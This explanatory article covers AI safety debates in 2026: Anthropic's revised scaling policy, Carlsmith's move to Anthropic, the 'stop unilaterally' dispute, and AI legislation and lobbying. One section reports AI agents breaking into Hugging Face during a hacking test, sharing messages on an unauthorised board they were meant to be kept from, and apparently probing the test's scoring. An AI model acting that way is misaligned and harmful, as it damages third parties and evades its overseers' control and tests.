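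According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky wrote that he might have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader who wanted to give him credit asked where he had said so beforehand. Well before version 3.0, another sceptic had argued in a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic probably wouldn't pause anyway.

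Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, criticised the policy on different grounds. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic has always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about the ordinary harm chatbots do now, and that it is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

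Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came round to most of it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception to escape it, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last because it was honest. But they pointed out that a real pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report admitting to high risk will cause much less alarm if the company releases the model anyway. They also argued that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

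This is the most persuasive criticism, because it accepts Anthropic's reasoning. The company's explanation for version 3.0 also applied in 2023, when it already had rivals that had promised nothing. Karnofsky effectively says so when he denies that any recent loss of hope in regulation prompted the revision. Anthropic may well have been right to abandon a promise it couldn't keep, but it had let people rely on that promise for more than two years.

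Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He reasoned that Anthropic describes its industry-wide recommendations as what safety would take, so if the company does less, it is by its own account not doing enough. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect.

The conditions for a delay are narrow. Anthropic must have, or be about to build, a model that could produce two years of AI progress in one. It must also have either clear evidence that nobody else will have such a model soon or strong evidence that every close competitor can show its own models are safe. It would have neither kind of evidence in a tight race against one careless company. Scott Alexander noted in *Open Thread 424* that Anthropic had expressed interest in the protesters' idea of a mutual pause,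 which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally accepted in principle, but that the new policy did not promise one.

### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith had left for Anthropic three months before version 3.0. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building has a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in this. He wrote that everyone who works there should face that fact directly.

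He also thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem. Luck would mean that people can control superintelligence without a big scientific advance. Otherwise, researchers would have to get that advance from somewhat weaker AI systems they have barely had time to study, whose work they increasingly can't check, and which might be working against them. They would do this under heavy commercial and political pressure, in a field where a serious mistake can't be corrected.

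He joined to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and what it should value. He raised a strong objection himself, which was that an instruction not to take over the world is easy to write, and most of the danger comes from systems that disobey their instructions. He answered that some of the danger comes from systems that obey, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. The wording may also affect whether people can misuse AI to seize power. He also wanted to see how an AI company worked after years of writing about them from a distance.

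His decision depended less than one might expect on whether Anthropic does more good than harm. He believes it probably does more good, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Anthropic can study dangerous behaviour in its own models, share the evidence and support regulation, and he feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. A new employee at a harmful company usually helps it do more of what it already does, so working there is harmful by default. But he thinks a particular job can be an exception, and says he knows people doing good safety work at companies much worse than Anthropic.

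He took the other objections seriously but did not claim to have answered them all. He agreed that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who work on AI safety, and said he was adding to the problem. To protect his independence, he arranged to write freely about AI as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He needs the company's approval only when he writes about his work there. If he can't write as he wants to, he will regard that as a strong reason to leave.

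In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader asked why someone who helps decide how Claude should behave would accept shares that lose value if he concludes that further training is unsafe. Another Anthropic employee said he hadn't noticed his shares influencing his judgement, and that his friends and his status at work probably biased him more. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, but he might still give them up later.

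He thinks a wiser world would not allow such a company to exist. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the present risk, and the only defensible reason he sees to build it is that someone else otherwise will. He would rather governments made sure that nobody built it. Until they do, he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some of its competitors say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. But he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

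### Is it wrong to work there?

One reader on the EA Forum thought Carlsmith had written a complete case against joining Anthropic and then joined. The reader called the decision unconscionable and said Carlsmith had overlooked the obvious alternative of opposing the company. The reader argued that he could have used his abilities to lobby for a treaty restraining Anthropic and everyone else. Other readers mostly disagreed, by 16 votes to 3 at one count.

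Carlsmith had partly answered this in the essay by arguing that a treaty would provide time, but somebody would have to use it to work out how to make AI safe. Employees of AI companies can also help bring about a treaty, since a warning from the people building a technology is hard to dismiss. That only works if the company lets them give it when it hurts sales, and Carlsmith says in a footnote that he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic making crippling sacrifices.

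Other critics object to the company's existence more than to any particular job. They think Anthropic hastened powerful AI by becoming another serious competitor, and that all its safety research could not make up for the lost time. Its supporters reply that without Anthropic, the race would be among companies such as OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and fewer people inside the competing companies would worry about extinction.

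People who agree that AI is very dangerous still disagree about whether to work at Anthropic. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance above 10% within a decade and saying that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Carlsmith had named Hubinger as an example of someone who was right to work there. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, most likely because they disagree about how much a worried employee can change.

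Karnofsky's experience suggests that a safety advocate who joins Anthropic can change a great deal. He arrived from the AI safety community and within about a year had persuaded the company to rewrite its most important safety policy. Critics can reply that he removed the commitment they valued most. His case is poor evidence that outsiders will like how safety advocates use their influence inside the company. The views of other staff matter too. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's technical staff understand the danger better than their counterparts elsewhere, but that many people at the company expect to muddle through because they run things more competently than their rivals.

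### "You can't do safety from second place"

On 29 September 2026 Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin listed the remark among reasons to doubt that the company still put safety first. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better but stood by the idea behind the remark, writing that a company has far more power to raise the industry's standards when it is at the frontier.

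Taken literally, Heck's claim is wrong. Anthropic did safety research for years before it had the best model, and it published the first scaling policy while it was behind OpenAI. The people who thought it had promised to stay behind had supported it because they believed a company could do safety work from second place.

A better argument for wanting to lead is that a company in second place can't slow the race by stopping. Under version 3.0, a significant lead is also one of the few things that would oblige Anthropic to slow down, though only for as long as the lead lasts. If Anthropic is six months ahead and needs two years to make a model safe, it would have to delay at most six months, and could then continue with a model it couldn't show to be safe.

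Heck's view also makes it less likely that Anthropic would ever drop out, as Carlsmith thinks it might one day have to. If safety depends on being first, giving up the lead looks like giving up safety, and there is always a rival close enough to justify carrying on. Karnofsky has said that if he ran such a company, he would stop once an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he only suspected this, he would first ask whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and keep going.

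## The 2026 dispute over stopping unilaterally

In the second half of 2026, safety advocates argued publicly about a question Karnofsky had raised: whether a company that stopped building AI would persuade governments to act or only make them laugh. By then AI agents had attacked a real company, researchers were resigning over the danger, and Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

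### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essays

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own and had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was supposed to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

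OpenAI then unilaterally stopped part of its work. It reported in "Path to Astra" that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It later had to withdraw what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*. By the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's newest model on one broad index of ability, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. A developer can evidently stop some of its work for a few weeks and stay near the front, but no frontier company has tried stopping for a year.

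More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026). Pacing is less strict than stopping, since a company can slow down and keep building. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US contrasts the two in Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI.

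Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. None of these steps required anyone to stop. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which a company can take alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

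In a sequel late in the year, Amodei listed five elements that he thought any effective AI law should include, and described what Anthropic had already done towards them. He argued that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices could make it "very small". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require.

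Around the same time, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI published a measure of how well its basic models predict text and suggested that it could help people track the speed of progress. Any agreement on pace would need such a measure. But the companies were still preparing to go faster. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which includes $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei disputed parts of the list.

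### The plans in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project had proposed a much more ambitious plan in July in *AI 2040*. Its *AI 2027* scenario was a forecast, but the new one is a recommendation, which the group calls Plan A. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each checks that the other complies. Researchers spend the extra decade on alignment, and governments try to spread the technology's power widely and keep their decisions reversible.

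This is a slowdown only compared with what the authors otherwise expect. By the mid-2030s in the story, just 8% of Americans do paid work. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only delay it until the world is ready. MIRI's supporters could accept the delay, but some people who want a pause hope that superintelligence never arrives.

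Proposals for a pause vary in strictness. Plan S relies on a global pause agreement, and the main objection is that the agreement would eventually break down and leave everyone where they started. Another variant tightly restricts the supply of computing power but lets researchers keep improving algorithms, though much more slowly because they would have fewer chips. One estimate is that this restriction alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. All of these proposals require governments to act together.

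Kokotajlo stressed to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Plan A is a proposal and not a prediction. Scott Alexander likewise called it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It can show governments what to aim for, but it leaves open what companies and their employees should do if governments don't act. Alexander published his answer to that question at the end of October.

### Alexander's case against SURA

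Alexander's essay "Against SURA" is about people who want to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz quotes his summary of what they believe, which comes to three duties for anyone who takes alignment seriously:

1. An AI company should stop, even if it expects its rivals to carry on racing.
2. An employee should quit, whether the job is in safety or capabilities, and even if the company is better than its competitors.
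3. A country should ban or heavily restrict AI development, even if it expects other countries to continue.

Alexander supports a global pause, but thinks people should also plan for not getting one. He uses "Plan A" for every strategy that aims at a global pause, including Plan S, and "Plan C" for everything else. In the version of Plan C he hopes for, the companies that care most about alignment get as far ahead as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously capable, they stop and use the time their lead gives them to make it safe.

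Plan A benefits from public alarm, well-informed politicians and technology for checking whether anyone is cheating, while Plan C benefits from having people who take alignment seriously inside the leading companies. If 50 of the most worried researchers at one company resigned together, their departure might lead the evening news and help win a treaty. But if no treaty followed, the company would reach the critical moment without the people most likely to insist on stopping.

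Alexander thinks that will probably happen, because he doubts governments will agree to a pause. He therefore wants people to work for Plan A while keeping Plan C in good condition, which he considers the AI safety community's traditional strategy. In his view, SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is almost hopeless without a pause, that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help to win a pause. He thinks SURA may even make a pause less likely.

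Mowshowitz agreed that many of humanity's chances lie in futures without a global pause, and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he thought most efforts to raise awareness helped both plans, because a warning that alarms a senator can also alarm an engineer, who may then take safety more seriously. He accepted that an extreme form of SURA could damage Plan C, but expected reasonable forms to improve it. He also denied Alexander's claim that effective altruists and rationalists had reached a consensus in favour of SURA. He thought only a minority held even a weak version of it, and few held the full one.

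In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) sided with Alexander. He reasoned that a company needs a lead and some market power to take precautions such as more monitoring or a delayed training run. If the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up, and companies would take bigger risks. His post was sponsored by Mechanize, which wants to automate all work, though he said this had not affected his views. He also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. If so, companies have less reason to stop immediately, but campaigners also have longer to win a treaty.

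### Whether building it is wrong

Some supporters of SURA put the moral argument ahead of the strategic one. Mowshowitz begins his reply, "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He is not a deontologist (someone who judges actions by moral rules and not only by their results), but he says that building superintelligence under present conditions seems "rather deontologically evil". He allows that the benefits might sometimes justify building it anyway, as long as people admit what they are doing.

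Alexander compared working for an AI company with using its products, since customers help pay for the race. Mowshowitz found the comparison appalling. A researcher who improves a dangerous model contributes far more to it than someone with a monthly subscription. The comparison works better as a challenge to the view that every contribution, however small, is forbidden. But few people hold that view, and someone could reasonably object to building the model without objecting to using it.

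Elmore is less forgiving than Mowshowitz. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she says, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," and calls Joe Carlsmith a sellout. She has also argued for jailing AI developers. Public condemnation might discourage recruits, but it also gives employees who already have doubts a reason to stop listening. Shapira, who supports PauseAI US, himself asks whether her approach alienates allies for little benefit.

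Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a longtime admirer of Alexander, objected to Plan C on different grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argued from a principle he had learned partly from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander had praised logical debate because, unlike violence, it works better for people who are right.

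Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test. He compares it with the view of a technology entrepreneur who openly wants America to dominate AI. Alexander's version sounds much wiser, but Buterin argues that both make the same argument, that we are the good side and so should build powerful AI before the bad side does. Any company can argue this, including a Chinese company that sees Anthropic as the bad side. Buterin has some sympathy for Chinese laboratories that publish their models for anyone to use.

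Alexander answered that he favours win-win bargains. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. Alexander accepted that the companies might fail to agree, then offered analogies for supporting the better of two companies in a race that could end in extinction. Pace finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful and writes that holding out against so many critics shows bravery if Alexander is right and poor judgment if he is wrong.

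This reply addresses the charge that Alexander would rather win than compromise, but not Buterin's worry about what happens before anyone compromises. Plan C requires careful companies to widen their lead now, which gives their rivals a reason to hurry and to distrust any later offer to stop. A company could reduce this problem by promising now to pause whenever its rivals do, as the protesters had asked in March.

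### Whether resignations work

Mowshowitz thinks resigning from a leading company and raising the alarm obviously works. The weeks after Coxon left provide some evidence for this. Mowshowitz's *AI #189* describes a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept their worries quiet speak up once others do. It mentions another resignation, press coverage and a day of testimony in New York City. The witnesses at the city council's hearing included recently departed employees.

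It is hard to know how much of this attention the resignations caused, because the Hugging Face attack had already made AI look dangerous and Amodei called for a slower pace within days of Coxon's departure. Attention is also not the same as a pause. But people who resign give up money and status to make their warning, so it is harder to dismiss as marketing than most warnings are. Executives who talk about extinction while selling AI are often accused of marketing.

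A worried employee can also quit a company only once. If Coxon had stayed, he might have objected to several dangerous decisions, or he might have had no influence on any of them. A safety researcher who can delay a release gives up more influence by leaving than one whose warnings managers ignore. In the same October roundup, Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, so some people may not get to choose whether to stay.

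Amodei's second essay offers some evidence that companies notice why people choose their jobs. He says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. According to him, once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a researcher who quits and says why might have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but suspects that some recruits say what they think Anthropic wants to hear.

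After the debate, Alexander proposed another option in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. He said the debate had not settled whether worried employees should quit or stay and fight, but had put him in touch with organisers on both sides. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was already helping those who wanted to stay. Alexander thinks it could borrow methods from the labour movement without necessarily forming an official union. Skilled AI researchers are so scarce that if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, their employer would want to negotiate.

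Alexander says American law protects two or more workers who act together over working conditions, and that many safety issues count as working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers and the size of safety teams. He considers recursive self-improvement a good first issue because it would automate the researchers' own jobs, which worries even those who don't fear extinction. A strike over a safety issue unrelated to working conditions wouldn't have the same legal protection, but he expects companies would still hesitate to fire researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each.

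Alexander imagines OpenAI's managers ordering researchers to switch to a design that makes a model harder to monitor. The researchers object, and Sam Altman says that Anthropic will build it first if they refuse. The researchers could then call their counterparts at Anthropic and ask whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build it. Alexander says negotiations between unions attract less scrutiny under competition law than negotiations between companies, so the employees might make a deal that their managers couldn't.

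A joint strike by employees of both companies is a better plan than isolated resignations for anyone who mainly fears that a rival will carry on, because work at both would stop at the same time. It also keeps worried people in their jobs. But it works only if enough researchers share the worry, and it doesn't help against a company in China or one whose staff are happy to race. The threat to strike also depends on some researchers being willing to leave if it fails, so those who would quit and those who would stay may depend on each other.

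### The odds of a pause and the value of a lead

Alexander has long doubted that a pause will happen. In *Open Thread 424* he called the March protesters' demand for a mutual pause reasonable, but so unlikely to be met that the protests would do more to raise awareness than to bring a pause about. There has since been some progress that would help with a pause, though none of it commits anyone to one. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September allowed them to meet and agree on safety standards, and the United States and China announced a dialogue about superintelligence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered a prize of $5–20 million for helping AI laboratories inspect one another.

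The case for relying on Plan C depends just as much on how well it would work. Alexander puts his overall p(doom) at 25%. He told Oliver Habryka that a really good version, which he calls Plan C+, would have a more than 90% chance of working, because it would be a much better situation than he expects. Habryka thought it was wild to expect a single company or country to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. He would risk war to stop a foreign laboratory working towards superintelligence. Alexander answered that this would matter only if the US government took alignment very seriously and China's didn't, which he considers unlikely.

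Even a lead of 6 to 12 months may be optimistic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it matters. CA23 describes Anthropic's real strategy as racing to the most capable AI it can control, pausing to use its lead to work on alignment, and then gambling on a decisive act to secure the world. CA23 concedes that this is one of the few fully worked-out plans anyone has and might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible.

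The length of the lead matters a great deal. If AI systems made alignment research ten times faster, a twelve-month lead would allow ten years' worth of work, and a three-week lead about seven months' worth. The company would also need to know how far behind its rivals were, because under Plan C it would wait until the last possible moment before they caught up. If it overestimated its lead, a careless rival would release its AI first, and if it underestimated its lead, it would release its own AI sooner than it had to.

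Alexander is more hopeful about alignment partly because he thinks models pick up some human virtue by imitating people, before training for correct answers corrupts them. Mowshowitz called this claim highly misleading at best and possibly the worst thing in the essay. The two agree that if Plan C succeeded, it would be because researchers strung together imperfect methods until AI systems could take over alignment research. Mowshowitz thinks this might work, but that someone could reasonably put the chance of failure above 90%. The methods may not be good enough, the companies may carry them out badly, or people may solve alignment and then use the resulting AI in a way that still ends in disaster.

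### How much a campaign would have to achieve

A simple model shows how these beliefs fit together. It is only an illustration, and none of the people in the dispute proposed it. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and *c* the chance that it survives if there isn't. The overall chance of survival is:

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*

Now suppose a campaign for SURA raises the chance of a pause by *x*, but lowers the chance of surviving without one by *d*, because careful people leave the leading companies. The overall chance becomes:

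(*p* + *x*)*a* + (1 − *p* − *x*)(*c* − *d*)

The campaign breaks even when the two are equal, so it has to raise the chance of a pause by at least:

*x* = (1 − *p*)*d* ÷ (*a* − *c* + *d*)

The table uses an assumed 10% chance of a pause without the campaign. The other numbers are invented, though the last row is consistent with Alexander's overall p(doom) of 25%.

| View of alignment | Survival with a pause | Survival without one | Loss from the campaign | Rise in the chance of a pause needed |
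|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly hard | 80% | 40% | 10 points | 18 points |
| Nearly hopeless without a pause | 80% | 5% | 5 points | 5.6 points |
| The same, with a smaller loss | 80% | 5% | 1.25 points | 1.5 points |
| Nearly hopeless even with a pause | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 45 points |
| Probably manageable | 90% | 73.3% | 10 points | 34 points |

In the first row, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 28% to do no harm. In the second, it would have to raise that chance to only about 16%, even though it eliminates any chance of surviving without a pause. The third row may be a fairer comparison with the first, because in both the campaign removes a quarter of the chance of surviving without a pause. In the third row, it would have to raise the chance of a pause by only 1.5 percentage points.

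The difference comes mostly from how much there is to lose, since someone who thinks Plan C will almost certainly fail gives up very little by damaging it, while Alexander would give up a good chance of success. Two people can therefore agree about politics, and even about how many researchers a campaign will drive out, and still disagree about whether to support it. But pessimism about alignment favours SURA only if a pause would help. In the fourth row people probably die either way, so the campaign has to achieve more to be worth supporting than Alexander would require.

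The formula assumes a trade-off that Mowshowitz and Alexander each partly deny. Mowshowitz could object that if resignations and warnings also make companies more careful, there is no loss to make up, and any increase in the chance of a pause is worth having. Alexander has the opposite objection, that if SURA makes a pause less likely, it fails on both counts, at least for anyone who thinks a pause would improve the odds.

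For a single employee, both effects are tiny, so only their ratio matters. On the numbers in the first row, resigning is worthwhile if it adds more than 2.25 times as much to the chance of a pause as it takes from the chance of surviving without one. If the chance of surviving without a pause is 5%, the required ratio falls to 1.2. A well-known scientist with no influence over her employer might easily exceed both ratios, while an unknown engineer who runs an important safety check might not reach either.

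The model also treats a pause as all or nothing. A deal between two companies, or a few months' delay, could save lives without counting as a global pause. A pause could also collapse after five years, which is the main objection to Plan S, so the 80% in the table may be too high. The model counts only survival, so it leaves out people who die of diseases that AI might have cured and the danger that whoever controls AI will rule everyone else. People who think building such a machine is wrong in itself won't be persuaded to help by the numbers in the table.

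Finally, the chance of a pause and the chance of surviving without one are linked. If alignment is very hard, AI systems will probably do more alarming things before anyone loses control of them, and those events will make governments more willing to stop. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face could raise the odds of a pause and lower people's confidence in surviving without one. Both changes would reduce how much a campaign for stopping unilaterally has to achieve.

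## Legislation, lobbying and the political campaign against effective altruism

Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about whether worried researchers should resign, but both would like governments to act. Safety advocates have tried both strategies that Holly Elmore described. In the inside game, they quietly advise officials, and in the outside game, they campaign publicly so that politicians fear losing votes if they do nothing.

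For years effective altruists preferred to advise officials quietly. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they feared that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to, since Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* as a warning, yet it helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But quiet advice works best while few people care about a subject. Once an industry spends money against a bill, officials want to know how many voters support it.

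### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to start the year before. Some of the fellows worked for senators who were drafting AI legislation. Outside groups have long paid for expert staff in Congress, where offices have small budgets and few technical specialists. But critics objected that Open Philanthropy had strong views about AI and ties to companies that the legislation would regulate. They feared the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes and steer it towards licensing rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.

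Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their beliefs about catastrophic risk or pursue particular policies. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. Politico had shown who paid the fellows, but not that anyone told them what to advise. But a funder can influence policy without giving instructions. A senator with a free adviser on AI safety, and none on how employers use AI to reject job applicants, will probably hear more about safety.

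The quiet approach also left effective altruists with few political allies. Transformer quotes a former Biden official as saying that Silicon Valley sees them as just to the right of the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil".

### California's SB 1047

The first big public fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced in February 2024. Its final version covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more computation than any developer was known to have used at the time. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect their models from theft, be able to shut them down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill aimed to prevent disasters such as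 a biological attack that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage.

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

In July, Anthropic asked for amendments to the bill, which would have let the state sue a company for an inadequate safety plan before anything went wrong. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and it wanted courts to consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company was liable. It also asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency. Legislators accepted much of this in August, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits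 probably outweighed its costs.

Many safety advocates thought the amended bill was a useful first step. It would have turned voluntary promises into legal duties, at a small cost to companies that were already spending $100 million on a model, and legislators could have strengthened it later. Others thought it was now too weak. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company from causing an ordinary disaster, but nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Some also worried that making enemies of the whole industry over such a modest bill would hurt them politically.

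Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out large, expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It kept the 10²⁶-operation threshold, the safety plans, the incident reports and the whistleblower protections, but left out the yearly audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophes. New York then passed the RAISE Act, a similar law by the state legislator Alex Bores, which takes effect in January 2027.

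SB 1047's supporters can therefore say that it prepared the way for later laws. But the provisions that survived mostly require companies to tell the public and the government about risks. A company that honestly reports a serious danger can satisfy much of SB 53 and still release the model.

### The super PACs

Leading the Future, a political network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. It was built around super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers wanted light federal rules in place of state laws. That October, Wiener and Bores both announced runs for Congress, as Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported.

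A rival network, Public First, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* names Anthropic and Dario Amodei among its funders. It is less clear how much of Anthropic's money paid for campaigning. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the EA Forum, says that the company's $20 million donation to Public First Action could legally pay only for education and public awareness.

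The networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. His defeat gave other legislators reason to fear that writing an AI safety law might hurt them politically. But the contest also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI's employees were so angry that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Separately, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a post saying that Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political spending.

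Other supporters of AI regulation did better that day, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, beat a sitting state senator of his own party by 69.5% to 30.5%. The White House had called his AI safety bill "unfixable" in February, and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republicans, though his victory doesn't prove that voters chose him for the bill.

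By November, Public First had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates had won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Donating to candidates who would have won anyway may make them more receptive later, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress.

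Campaign spending doesn't guarantee that a politician will be receptive to the funders' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

### Whether to join the populists

Many Americans dislike AI because they worry about their jobs, surveillance, and the data centres that companies are building near their homes. These concerns have little to do with human extinction, and safety advocates disagree about whether to ally with the people who hold them.

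Advocates of a broad coalition point out that the public is already angry and that safety advocates are few. The protest outside Anthropic in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. In a survey two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts named insularity among the field's biggest mistakes. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that people's more immediate worries don't mean "they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. On this view, someone who joins a campaign over jobs may later listen to an argument about losing control of AI.

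Other advocates have long feared that everyday complaints would push catastrophic risk out of legislation. People with those complaints and people worried about catastrophe want different things. A company can answer a town's complaint about electricity prices by paying for its own power station, which does nothing to make its models safer. If one city bans data centres, the company can build in another. Enough bans might slow AI development by making computing power scarce, but a city council can't inspect a model or order an audit.

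A coalition with populists could still help with audits, because a legislator who has campaigned against AI companies has less reason to fear offending them. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, combined the two messages in his victory speech that November, accusing technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause extinction.

The greater danger for safety advocates is that AI becomes a partisan issue. Democrats took the most advantage of the anger in 2026, and an AI law will need Republican votes. Fiefia's bill and his primary suggest that some Republicans would support such a law, but doing so will be harder for them if voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

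### The quarrel over a federal bill

AI companies dislike following different rules in different states, and most want a federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws. Safety advocates fear that a weak federal law would replace stronger state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

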